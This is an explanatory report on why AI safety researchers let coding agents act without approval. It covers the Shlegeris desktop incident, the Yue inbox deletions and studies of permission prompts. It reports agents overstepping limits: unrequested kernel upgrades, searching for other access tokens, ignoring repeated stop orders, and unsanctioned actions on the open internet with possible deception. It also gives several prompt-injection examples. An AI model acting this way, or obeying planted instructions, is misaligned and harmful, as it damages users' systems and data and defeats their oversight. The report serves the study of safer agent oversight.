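# Why safety experts tolerate risky AI agent behavior in informal settings

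## What does it mean to tolerate a risky agent action?

An AI agent is a language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that carries out a task by running commands, editing files or using online services. Agents have spread quickly among programmers. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys by the developer site Stack Overflow in which 31% of developers reported using agents in 2025 and 59% in a smaller follow-up in April 2026. Some people who study AI risks or defend against them for a living also use agents. Some of them let an agent act on their own computers without approving its actions, and a few have watched an agent do something nobody asked for and let it continue. How much this behavior needs explaining depends on what they let happen and what they knew at the time.

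### How an agent acts, and what can stop it

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026) explains the basic mechanism of Codex, the company's coding agent. A program on the user's machine sends the user's request to the model, along with instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command that lists the files in a folder. The program runs the command, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. One round of work can include hundreds of commands, and its main product is often the changed files on the machine rather than the final answer.

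An agent's model only produces text, and a separate program turns that text into action, so someone can step in before an action runs. A permission prompt asks the user to approve one action at that point. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Manual mode lets the agent read files freely but requires approval for most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Bypass mode, which users often call "YOLO mode", removes the prompts, with a few exceptions such as a command to delete the user's home directory. In Auto mode, a second model allows or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic made Auto mode the default for most individual and team subscriptions in August 2026, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

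Permission settings control whether the agent asks before acting, while a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, limits what an action can reach once it runs. A sandbox has to limit access to both files and the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out the user's SSH keys, the files that let one computer log in to another, and that without file limits, it could break out of the sandbox and reach the network. Sandboxes can also have gaps. Bolin notes that the one in Codex covers only the agent's own command-line tool, and that tools a user connects from elsewhere must enforce their own limits.

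Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* advises that isolation matters most when the agent runs unattended or with few permission prompts, and recommends bypass mode, which turns off those prompts, only inside isolated environments. A researcher who uses this mode puts very little at risk in an empty virtual machine, but a good deal on a laptop with a logged-in email account.

Permissions also don't establish whether anyone wanted the action. One engineer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had given an agent access to a whole workspace but asked it to change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which broke no technical limit but was not what the engineer had asked for. This report calls such an action unsanctioned because the person responsible neither requested it nor meant to allow it.

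### Why an agent does something dangerous

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* names four causes of risky agent actions. The most familiar is overeager behavior, in which the agent pursues the user's goal by means the user would not have approved. In one case from the company's internal log, an agent hit a login error and began searching the machine's settings and files for other access tokens instead of asking for help. In an honest mistake, the agent has the facts wrong. For example, it deletes a colleague's branch (a separate line of work in a code repository) because it believes the branch is its own. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. A file might contain an instruction to post the project's stored passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent does so.

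The remaining cause is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. In spring 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, but reports from later that year make that statement harder to rely on. In August, Scientific American reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had found agents taking unsanctioned actions on the open internet while attempting a cybersecurity challenge, with "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours". The agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They were still working on the assigned challenge, so overeagerness might explain much of what they did, though it explains deception less well. The researcher Ajeya Cotra went further about an incident at OpenAI, calling it "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Platformer.

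Someone watching an agent usually sees the action and has to guess the cause. An agent that opens a password file could be overeager, mistaken, hijacked or misaligned, and the command on the screen would look the same. Anthropic observes that overeager actions are tricky to catch because they resemble reasonable problem-solving. A person who lets such an action continue may assume that the agent is merely being too helpful. That assumption may well be right most of the time, but it is most dangerous when the cause is prompt injection, the threat that most worries the software developer Simon Willison. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, distinguishes prompt injection from accidental damage because someone has planted the instructions on purpose.

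### Four acts that people call toleration

A person tolerates a risky action or arrangement when they knowingly let it continue even though they could have stopped it. At least four acts fit that description, and they differ in what the person knows.

A user can waive approval of an agent's actions in advance. The first time someone starts an interactive Claude Code session in bypass mode, they must respond to a dialog about accepting responsibility for actions taken without checks. The program saves the answer and does not show the dialog again, according to Anthropic. The user accepts this arrangement before there is any dangerous action to judge, and one click may cover months of future commands. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues described the attitude as crossing their fingers and hoping.

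Someone who watches an agent take an unrequested action and lets it continue knows much more about what they are allowing. The best-known example comes from Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organization Redwood Research. His agent had logged in to his Linux desktop, where his account gave it full control of the system. Without being asked, it began upgrading software, including the kernel, the core of the operating system, and then edited the machine's startup settings. "At this point I was amused enough to just let it continue," he wrote in an account reprinted in Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence*. Shlegeris could see what the agent was doing and could have stopped it.

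A person can tolerate a risky action after the fact by noticing it and not reporting it. Suppose an engineer finds that an agent used a colleague's access token, and nothing broke. Saying nothing takes no time, but the colleague has no reason to replace the token, and nobody else learns from the near miss (an event that could have caused serious harm but did not). The arrangement that led to the event also stays in place. Silence also reduces the evidence available about such actions. Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real overeager actions, drawn from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or it was flagged afterward. An action that an employee saw and let pass would be missing from that set unless it was flagged later.

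Finally, someone can review an action and decide that it need not stop. In auto mode, for example, Claude Code lists recently blocked actions, and the user can rerun one with manual approval. A user who reads a blocked command, finds it harmless and reruns it is exercising human oversight as intended. A research team that examines an odd test run and keeps it going may be doing the same. The decision can still be a bad one if the reviewers misread the cause or never intended to stop the run, whatever they found. But it differs from amusement or silence because someone considered whether to stop the action, and others can later examine the reasons.

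A person tolerates a risky action only if they notice it and knowingly allow it. Failing to notice appears to be common. In the basic test in *Are You Sure?* (2026), an experiment on how people perceive threats that arise through AI agents, only 8.6% of users perceived the risk, and experts in the subject of the task could do worse than beginners. The paper's explanation is that experts used their knowledge to check what the agent produced but trusted how it worked. Risky actions are also easy to miss in ordinary practice, since only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed reported logging or auditing agent actions.

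Tolerating an action is harder to distinguish from not noticing it when people make themselves less likely to notice. A user who approves a prompt without reading it has not tolerated the command inside it, but if they know they have stopped reading prompts, they are tolerating that habit. Partial knowledge also makes tolerance hard to judge. An interviewee told Salerno and colleagues about refusing several of Codex's requests, after which the agent stopped asking and kept working. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals.

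### What makes a setting informal

A setting is informal when the agent's work doesn't go through the checks a company applies before a change reaches its customers. Examples include personal computers, side projects and internal research runs. Of the practitioners who answered the permission questions from Salerno and colleagues, 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects.

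Informal practice can still be strict. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of security awareness among users of AI coding assistants, describes engineers who had worked out their own rules without guidance from their employers. One had taken away his agent's permission to write files, and another said he would halt an agent at any sign of a script he had not asked for. Serious work does not guarantee close attention, either. Wu and colleagues found that developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure people or disrupt operations, reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did for six of the seven types of action in the survey.

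The more important difference among informal settings is who is harmed when something goes wrong. Shlegeris owned the desktop his agent damaged, and an owner is entitled to take that risk. An owner has less right to take it if the computer also holds other people's messages or a login to an employer's systems.

On an internal research run, other people bear most of the losses. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that deleted branches from a shared repository after misreading an instruction, and another that attempted changes to a production database. Anthropic reported that, in a separate case, auto mode blocked commands that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of AI chips. Actions in the UK institute's test reached beyond the institution to the open internet. An employee may treat a research run as casually as a side project because no customer will see the result,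 but cannot accept a loss on behalf of colleagues or strangers.

### What kinds of evidence exist

First-person accounts are the only direct source for motives. A log would not have recorded that Shlegeris was amused, for example. But there are few such accounts, and people choose which ones to write. Losing a desktop in a strange incident makes a good story, but someone who let an agent damage an employer's systems has strong reasons to keep quiet.

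Usage data cover far more people and do not depend on memory. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. This figure combines sessions in isolated virtual machines, where the company recommends the mode, with sessions on unprotected laptops. It also does not show users' motives or count safety researchers separately.

In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. A research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and most did. Because the experiment put every tester in the same situation, it cleanly measures how often they let a dangerous command through. But it can't distinguish testers who noticed the danger and tolerated it from those who never read the prompt. The testers were also working in an environment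 built for the study, with none of their own projects at stake.

Surveys can cover both habits and beliefs, but they record only what people report about themselves. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73% of respondents believed they fully understood their agents' behavior, but almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. Online recruitment also draws submissions that researchers have to reject. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and kept 203, and in five of the rejected ones the respondent identified itself as a bot or language model.

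Establishing cause is even harder. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. Heavy use could explain this difference, since heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, but they treat the result as exploratory and draw no causal conclusion.

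Accident studies, unlike a single survey, follow an organization over years. The best known is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of how NASA came to accept a known fault before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Because such studies begin from a disaster, they reveal little about organizations that took similar risks without one. They also apply to a researcher at a laptop only by analogy.

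No published study appears to have asked AI safety researchers directly why they tolerate risky agent actions. The "experts" in this literature are usually programmers. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), for instance, combines 13 field observations with a survey of 99 experienced developers. Even programmers have rarely been asked the closest question. Salerno and colleagues drafted a survey item on unexpected agent behavior but removed it after a trial because the fixed answers felt too restrictive, so their evidence on it comes from 18 interviews. Much of the answer for safety researchers therefore has to be inferred from a few personal accounts and from the behavior of other groups. Inferring it from programmers is unreliable because safety researchers have spent far more time thinking about how agents go wrong, which could make them warier or more confident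 that they can tell a harmless oddity from a dangerous one.

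## Why do safety researchers let agents act without approval?

Two people who work on AI safety have described in some detail how they lost control of an agent. In September 2024 an agent left Buck Shlegeris's desktop computer unable to start. In February 2026 another deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta. Each had made several small decisions along the way, most of them before the agent did anything strange.

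### Shlegeris and the desktop

Shlegeris was using his own agent, a short program that ran commands from Anthropic's Claude on his laptop and sent the results back to Claude. He wanted to log in to his desktop from the laptop but didn't know the desktop's address on the local network. In a post reprinted in Neowin's *Rogue AI goes Admin-mode, installs updates that the PC could never reboot*, he says he asked the agent to make the connection, walked away and forgot he had started it.

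Shlegeris had already decided what the agent could do in his absence. His standing instructions appear at the start of the session log, which he published under his username as bshlgrs (2024), *agent_log.txt*. He told the agent to continue without his help whenever it could. It had to ask before emailing people, but not before installing software. He also told it to include a command in nearly every message, which left it no obvious way to stop once it had finished.

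The agent first logged in to the wrong computer, one that the instructions mentioned, and Shlegeris corrected it. It then searched the local network, found the desktop and connected, which was all he had asked it to do. But the agent went on to check the disk space, run a test program and read the system logs, and it began installing updates within a minute or so of logging in. Nothing interrupted it because the desktop let his account run administrator commands without a password.

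The damage probably began with a restart at the wrong moment. The agent wrote that the upgrade was at a critical stage and that interrupting it could leave the system in an inconsistent state. In the same message, it gave the command for restarting the machine, to be used only after the upgrade had finished. Shlegeris's program seems to have run that command straight away, as it did with other commands in the model's messages. The desktop dropped off the network and came back with the new kernel only partly installed. The agent then added the new kernel to the boot menu and restarted the machine again, but it did not come back. The log lists a startup file for each of the older kernels but none for the new one, which may be why.

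Shlegeris writes that he returned after ten minutes, saw that the agent had upgraded the system and edited the boot settings, and was amused enough to let it continue. In the log, the final restart comes immediately after the boot-menu change, so he may have had only seconds to step in. Before that restart, the desktop was still running on its old kernel, and someone who stopped the agent then could probably have repaired the installation.

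It's not entirely clear whether Shlegeris had authorized the upgrade. He had not asked for it, and connecting to the desktop did not require it, but he had told the agent in writing that it could install software without asking. He presumably meant software that a task needed, but he did not include that limit in the instructions.

### Yue and the inbox

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers as a personal assistant. Yue ran hers on a Mac mini and gave it orders from her phone. It had worked well for weeks on what she called a toy inbox before she used it on her real one. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduced, she says she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. She had also removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's settings files, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety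 director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a session grows past that limit, the agent program condenses the earlier text, a step called compaction. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and in the process the agent lost her instruction to wait. The toy inbox had presumably never been large enough, so weeks of success there had not tested whether the agent would retain the instruction after compaction.

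At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times, the last time in capitals. It kept running commands, including one labeled a "nuclear option" that would trash all mail older than February 15 except what was on a keep list. She ran to the Mac mini and shut down the agent's processes.

Yue's instruction to wait looked like an approval step, but it was text sent to the model and worked only if the agent remembered it. Her orders to stop were also text, and the model could fail to act on them. By contrast, a permission prompt is part of the program that runs the commands, so compaction does not remove it.

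Only Shlegeris tolerated the agent's action itself. Yue tried to stop the deletions as soon as she understood them, but she had accepted the risk earlier, when she gave an agent that could delete mail access to an inbox she cared about, with only one sentence of instruction to restrain it. When someone on X asked whether she had been testing the agent's guardrails on purpose, she called it a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident. Her case helps explain why a careful person grants an agent access, but not why someone watching an agent misbehave would let it continue.

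### "Nothing terrible has happened yet"

The fullest criticism of the habit from within the field is *--dangerously-skip-permissions*, a January 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Its title is the option that starts Claude Code in bypass mode. The post complains that some "AI-safety-focused people" often let coding agents run "completely unrestricted", and responds to the reasons they might give. The complaint is based on one person's observation, and the post gives no count of how many people do this.

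One reason is that a great many people use coding agents and no catastrophe has followed. This is evidence of safety because a common and severe kind of accident would have shown up by now. Experience with particular models adds to this evidence. In *My fireside chat about agentic engineering at the Pragmatic Summit* (2026), Willison says that Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to earn his trust, and that he was confident it would not do anything stupid on kinds of problems he had seen it handle before. A safety researcher who has watched hundreds of sessions could reasonably say the same.

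The LessWrong post accepts most of this but objects to the habit it creates. Models improve every few months while a user's settings stay the same, so a person can end up running a much more capable agent with permissions they chose for a weaker one. The post asks people to state in advance what they are willing to lose, such as every file on the machine, so that they notice when they are risking more than that.

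Willison also describes a limit to his trust. He calls models "incredibly gullible by design", and an agent's good work on ordinary tasks reveals little about how it will behave when it reads instructions that an attacker has planted. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), he wonders whether anyone will care about such attacks before one does serious economic harm.

According to the post, someone who lets Claude run code unattended would "probably be fine (as of January 2026)". The UK AI Security Institute's later finding about agents on the open internet makes it harder to say without qualification that "nothing has happened". But that finding came from a cybersecurity challenge, which is very different from tidying a programmer's files, so it doesn't refute the post's reassurance for everyday use.

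Some safety researchers may also hold a version of this reason that few other programmers would think of. They may think the real danger will arrive all at once, with a system that can improve itself. On this view, today's agents are too weak to cause a catastrophe and the dangerous system would get around any restriction, so the settings on a laptop make no difference in either case. The post associates this view with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its warnings about superhuman AI, but admits that this is partly a caricature, since MIRI has not called current models harmless. The post responds that agents can do a lot of damage short of catastrophe, for example by running malicious code or stealing information. It compares guarding against this damage to clearing asbestos from a roof, which people should still do even if a nuclear power threatens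 their country.

One commenter suggested that handling today's agents carefully could set a norm for later ones, although the effect might be too small to matter. Another had never seen anyone argue that generous permissions would doom humanity, and expected the more mundane result that the user's system would be "trashed" and the information on it misused.

### "The loss is small, and it's mine"

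One reason is that owners have a right to risk their own property. If an agent wipes a machine that its owner can reinstall in an afternoon, nobody else has grounds to complain. In *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast* (2026), Willison applies this principle to software that people build for themselves with AI. If its bugs can hurt only the builder, he says, "go wild". The LessWrong post likewise raises no objection to someone knowingly accepting a small chance of losing their files.

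However, a personal machine usually gives access to much more than its owner's files. Alpert (2025) points out in *I don't want AI agents controlling my laptop* that desktop operating systems were not really built to isolate programs from each other. An agent running under the user's account can therefore use much of what the user can, including logins the user set up years ago and has forgotten.

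In Shlegeris's own session, his instructions gave the agent the addresses of two other machines, and it logged in to one of them by mistake before it found the desktop. When it later connected with detailed output switched on, the bshlgrs log recorded three SSH keys ready for use on the laptop. The file name of one begins with "rr", which might stand for Redwood Research, and the label on another contains someone else's first name, but it isn't clear from the names what the keys opened. The desktop was also running Tailscale, a program that joins computers in different places into one private network. Shlegeris reported no damage to anything except the desktop, so the loss was small and his own, but little in the setup would have prevented a larger loss or one that affected other people.

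The risks of letting an agent manage an inbox are even less confined to the inbox's owner. In a Fortune column, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (2026), Kamal Ahmed remarks that Yue's inbox may be of supreme importance only to her. That is roughly true if the agent deletes her mail, since the people who wrote to her probably still have their copies. But an agent that can sort mail can also read it and could disclose what it says, which would affect senders who never agreed to the experiment.

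Willison calls the combination that makes disclosure possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted material and a way to send information out. An email assistant can easily have all three, because anyone can write to the inbox it reads. In his example, an attacker emails the assistant to say that its owner wants the latest password-reset messages forwarded. The attacker could use those messages to take over the owner's other accounts, perhaps including a work account.

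People also use the word "mine" too loosely. Willison (2025) quotes the engineer Steve Yegge, who likes to give his agents more and more freedom. Yegge had not yet given an agent access to his bank account, but he had let one into his production systems on Google Cloud. The agent wiped a database password and locked his network.

Someone can honestly give this reason if they run the agent on a spare machine with no work logins or other people's messages on it. A commenter on the LessWrong post similarly recommends using a system you don't care about and controlling which personal information goes onto it. The argument then depends on the agent's isolation rather than on ownership.

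### "The agent is isolated"

In *Living dangerously with Claude*, a talk to a meetup of Claude Code enthusiasts in San Francisco, Willison (2025) argued first that people should always use bypass mode, which lets the agent act without approval, and then that they should never use it. He reconciled the two positions by recommending a sandbox, ideally on somebody else's computer. If an attacker hijacks an agent in a container that Anthropic runs, the attacker can steal the source code inside it, but most of Willison's code is public anyway. He considers file access easy to limit and network access much harder.

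Sandboxing, when the agent really is sandboxed, is the best of these reasons because it reduces the harm an agent can do instead of excusing it. But the sandbox no longer contains the agent's work once the user takes it out. In a Hacker News discussion of Willison's talk, *Living Dangerously with Claude*, the user matthewdgreen noted that the code presumably ends up in a public repository or on a machine with network access. If an attacker controls the agent that wrote the code, sandboxing the agent "hardly seems like a sufficient defense". Willison doesn't address this in the talk. The user has to review the code before running it elsewhere, which uses up some of the time that bypass mode saved.

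A commenter on the LessWrong post argues that coding agents are already nearly as good as human experts at finding exploitable flaws, so even a virtual machine is not enough protection if it runs on a computer you depend on. This seems too strict for a researcher's daily work, since an agent that is fixing a test has no evident reason to attack its container. The argument is stronger when the agent is working on hacking tasks or may have read planted instructions.

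Sandboxes are also tedious to maintain. Anthropic admits that each new capability has to be configured and that anything that needs network or host access breaks the isolation. On a Mac, the Claude Code and Codex sandboxes both rely on a tool that Apple has labeled deprecated since at least 2017.

Convenience can lead even people who know the risks to let agents act without approval. At the Pragmatic Summit in February 2026, four months after the talk, Willison said that he mostly runs bypass mode directly on his Mac because it is convenient, although he is "the world's foremost expert on why you shouldn't do that". He tries not to give the agent material from code repositories he doesn't trust, but he still called the practice very risky. Ten days after publishing those remarks, Willison (2026) wrote that he still wanted his agents to run in a robust sandbox "by default".

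Willison is a software developer and not an AI safety researcher, but he named prompt injection and has warned about it since 2022. He also recommends sandboxes to others, so ignorance can't explain what he does on his Mac. The phrase "by default" suggests that the missing piece is a sandbox that takes no effort to use.

### "The prompts are useless anyway"

A commenter on the LessWrong post says Claude Code asks for about 100 permissions an hour, and nobody can tell which are dangerous without spending time on the details, so the commenter approves them without looking closely. In *Agentics*, a programmer describes pressing Enter every 30 seconds until, one day, "I snapped". The programmer then set Claude to always start in bypass mode, despite calling this "a terrible idea" and expecting the agent to erase the machine one day. Even Alpert, who finds bypass mode unnerving to watch, admits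 to usually approving whatever the agent asks.

According to Anthropic, users accept 93% of permission prompts. If people approve almost every prompt and have stopped reading them, turning the prompts off removes very little protection. It might even be more honest, because someone in bypass mode knows that nobody is checking.

This overlooks that a prompt makes the agent wait, even when nobody reads it properly. Shlegeris was out of the room when his agent started the upgrade, and he came back to a half-changed system. A prompt would have held the agent until he returned. He might still have approved the upgrade out of amusement, but he would have made that choice while the desktop was intact.

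Unread prompts are also a reason to find a better check. The commenter who complained about 100 prompts an hour suggested having another agent review them, which is how auto mode works. Another commenter had written a plugin that accepts routine prompts and leaves chosen ones to the user. In July 2026, staff at Anthropic told Willison that "almost every single person" at the company uses auto mode. If so, most people there no longer approve each action themselves but still have checks in place, and tedious prompts are not the only alternative to running bypass mode on an unprotected laptop.

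Willison is not convinced that a model can do this job. In his view, a filter that catches most attacks but still misses some is not a security defense. When auto mode first appeared in March 2026, he noted that its default settings let the agent install any outside package a project listed. That same morning, an attack had reached users through one such package, LiteLLM.

### "The time saved is large"

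In his 2025 talk, Willison said that Claude Code in bypass mode feels like "a completely different product". He can leave the agent alone with a hard problem, whereas the ordinary mode needs constant attention. He once asked it to get a newly released text-recognition model running on unfamiliar Nvidia hardware. It took 40 minutes and three more prompts, and he had breakfast while it worked. He finished two other projects the same way within 48 hours.

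Safety researchers can argue more strongly than most programmers that the time saved by skipping approval is worth the risk. If their work lowers the chance of a catastrophe, the hours they save benefit everyone, and a wiped laptop may seem a minor loss by comparison. The field also encourages them to work fast. BlueDot, which trains people for AI safety work, tells its students in *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* that the most productive safety researchers use AI for coding, "and so should you". It also tells them to stay in control, and its advice is about coding with AI in general, not about bypass mode.

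The LessWrong post also says that agents are very useful and will become more so. It argues that probably no one can weigh the benefits against the risks fairly, because the benefits are concrete and the risks are invisible until something goes wrong. It recommends setting hard limits on the possible damage and then being as productive as possible within them.

The first of Willison's three example projects ran in a fresh container, and the other two began in Anthropic's hosted version of Claude Code, so they are evidence for using bypass mode inside a sandbox. Moving the same work to an unprotected laptop saves only the effort of setting up and maintaining the sandbox. That effort is real, but far smaller than the days of work people have in mind when they say the benefits outweigh the risks.

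Each approval takes attention that a researcher also needs for research, and even a small reduction in effort can feel large to someone who is tired. On Lenny's Podcast, Willison said that he can run four agents on four problems at once and is "wiped out for the day" by about 11 in the morning. A tired researcher who lets agents act without approval may not be comparing risks with benefits.

### "You have to use agents to understand them"

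Ordinary use reveals failures that tests miss, as in Yue's accident. She learned nothing about compaction in several weeks with a toy inbox, but ran into the problem almost at once with her real one. A safety researcher who knew agents only from published evaluations would probably have a worse sense of where they fail. Willison constantly gives models tasks that he expects them to fail, because an unexpected success shows him something that earlier models could not do. He calls that "cutting edge AI research". Yegge, as Willison quotes him, loosens the restrictions on his agents "just to see how far" he can push them.

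But researchers could learn most of this without an unprotected machine. Yue could have given the agent a copy of her full inbox and no access to the original. The copy would have been just as large, so it would probably have triggered the same compaction without putting her real email at risk. Shlegeris's agent could have made the same unrequested upgrade on a spare computer. A researcher who wants to learn from an agent's mistakes mainly needs realistic material and a full record of what happened.

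Shlegeris and Yue weren't running experiments, either. Shlegeris wanted to reach his desktop, and Yue wanted help with her email. They learned from the accidents by looking into them afterward, and other people could learn from them because they published what happened. Shlegeris's log is especially useful because readers can use it to trace the early restart, which his short post leaves out. Helping people understand agents is a good reason to publish an accident, but that goal did not lead to either of these accidents.

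### Curiosity and amusement

Shlegeris gave a different reason, amusement. He did not claim that the upgrade would help him or that he had judged it safe. Willison similarly described his three bypass-mode projects as "side quests" that represented "pure curiosity". He also sees "an element of sort of gambling and addiction" in how people use these tools, and he knows people who lose sleep because their agents could be working. A friend of his compares OpenClaw to a Tamagotchi, the digital pet of the 1990s.

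People decide about sandboxes and approval prompts before the agent starts, but the entertainment comes while they watch it run. A cost-benefit account that counts entertainment as just another benefit would miss this timing. Amusement can grow as the agent's behavior gets stranger, which is also when people have most reason to stop it. Safety researchers may be especially prone to keep watching. An agent that upgrades a kernel without being asked is a nuisance to most people, but it fascinates someone who studies agent misbehavior, and stopping it means never finding out what it would have done next. If that is right, expertise could sometimes delay an intervention. The idea rests on very little evidence, mainly a single sentence in which a man describes one evening.

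Other people encourage the amusement. In comments on the bshlgrs log, one reader wrote "Awesome" and another found Claude "so cute" as a system administrator. Willison's audience in San Francisco cheered when he told them to always use bypass mode, but not when he told them never to use it.

Someone who finds a lapse funny is more likely to post about it, so published accounts probably make amusement look more common than it is. Yue's experience gave others a reason to keep quiet. According to Ahmed, her post drew close to 10 million views, and a speaker at Mobile World Congress, a large technology conference in Barcelona, used it to ask whether anyone could trust agents if Meta's own head of AI safety could not control one. Ahmed writes that Yue became the most talked-about person at Meta for "being caught out", although she had reported the accident herself.

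## Does approving each action catch the dangerous ones?

One argument for bypass mode is that people catch almost no dangerous actions by reading permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic published a large experiment that tested this claim, along with data on how people use Claude Code.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

A research vendor showed each of 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command among the routine permission prompts of a coding session. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior the study measured. The study changed only the text displayed in the prompt, so approving the dangerous command did not run it.

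Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the dangerous command, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). People blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Human review added almost nothing to auto mode. Testers stopped only 6 commands that auto mode let through, while auto mode stopped 800 that a tester had approved. Together they would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%.

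The testers had little reason to be careful. The code wasn't theirs, they would have lost nothing if the machine were wiped, and they could reasonably assume that whoever set up the study had made it safe. Someone with years of research on a laptop would probably do better. But people who know they are being evaluated may try harder than usual, and the command was meant to be easy to spot. Human reviewers would have to be more than six times as good on real projects to match auto mode's score, though they could still be useful if they didn't.

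Fatigue is the most obvious explanation for the fall from 17% to 5%. If the vendor didn't choose the position of the dangerous prompt at random, some of the fall could also come from differences between testers, because those who got through more than 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result in the article that announced auto mode as the default. If the commands resembled those that Anthropic had designed auto mode to stop, the test favored auto mode. Anthropic describes the testers as "paid professional testers" in the article but as "paid developers" in the chart caption that Willison transcribed, and developers might read shell commands more easily. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that it still missed 11% of the commands,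 and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

### Where people catch more

Two smaller experiments from outside Anthropic found much higher catch rates. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers judged 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Those who saw an ordinary prompt stopped 45% of the unsafe requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached.

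Bad requests were far more common in these experiments than in Anthropic's, where each tester saw one planted command per session. These experiments also had short sessions, which left little time for fatigue. Rarity and repetition could explain much of the gap, although the studies also differed in their participants, tasks and how obvious the danger was.

Participants in Yan's study seem to have judged actions more by whether they looked useful or harmless than by whether they were part of the task. Of the 34 people who were asked to approve each action individually, 30 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it post publicly that the user was traveling. Nobody had asked for either action. Their behavior was closer to that of Shlegeris, who watched his agent upgrade the kernel, than to that of a tired programmer pressing Enter without reading.

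Even an attentive person may not have enough information to judge an action. In one example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The approval prompt looks fine because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, but it doesn't show the earlier step in which the agent copied the invoices.

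When the volunteers saw the original instructions and a summary linking the earlier steps to the request, they approved 24% of unsafe requests, compared with 55% for the ordinary prompt. They also took longer to decide, with a median of 33 seconds instead of 16, and approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. A plain log of the same facts worked nearly as well as the summary, and the difference could be due to chance. Missing information was presumably a smaller problem in Anthropic's experiment, since the danger was supposed to be clear from the command itself.

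### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use, and takes this as a sign that many of them click through by reflex. The figure alone doesn't show that. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who refused every dangerous prompt and no others would approve 99.9%, which is more than the actual rate. Most of the refusals by real users would then have other causes, such as the agent editing the wrong file.

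An approval rate depends on how carefully people read and how often the agent asks for something bad. A careful person with a well-behaved agent can approve 97% of prompts, and so can someone who reads none of them and occasionally refuses one. The tester experiment is more informative because every tester faced a command they should have refused.

Real agents probably ask to do something dangerous only rarely. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on the company's models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and someone presumably wanted many of those, such as sending an email to a customer.

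When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, much more often than they reject permission prompts, so they are evidently willing to say no. But a plan arrives once, describes the whole approach in ordinary language, and comes when a correction takes the least work. The higher rejection rate suggests that people read plans more closely. It doesn't mean they find danger in 39% of them, because rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for changes.

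Many experienced users would rather be consulted at moments like this. In a survey reported in *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on adjusting how much freedom coding agents have, 11 of 21 preferred check-ins at key milestones to constant interruption. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites evidence that experienced developers treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do, but an agent may not stick to its plan. The plan for Shlegeris's task would have been to find the desktop and connect to it, and he could have approved that without learning anything about the upgrade.

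Careful code review can also miss dangerous actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Someone who reads every line of the finished code can miss a command that deleted data or a file read that exposed a password, because neither has to leave a trace there.

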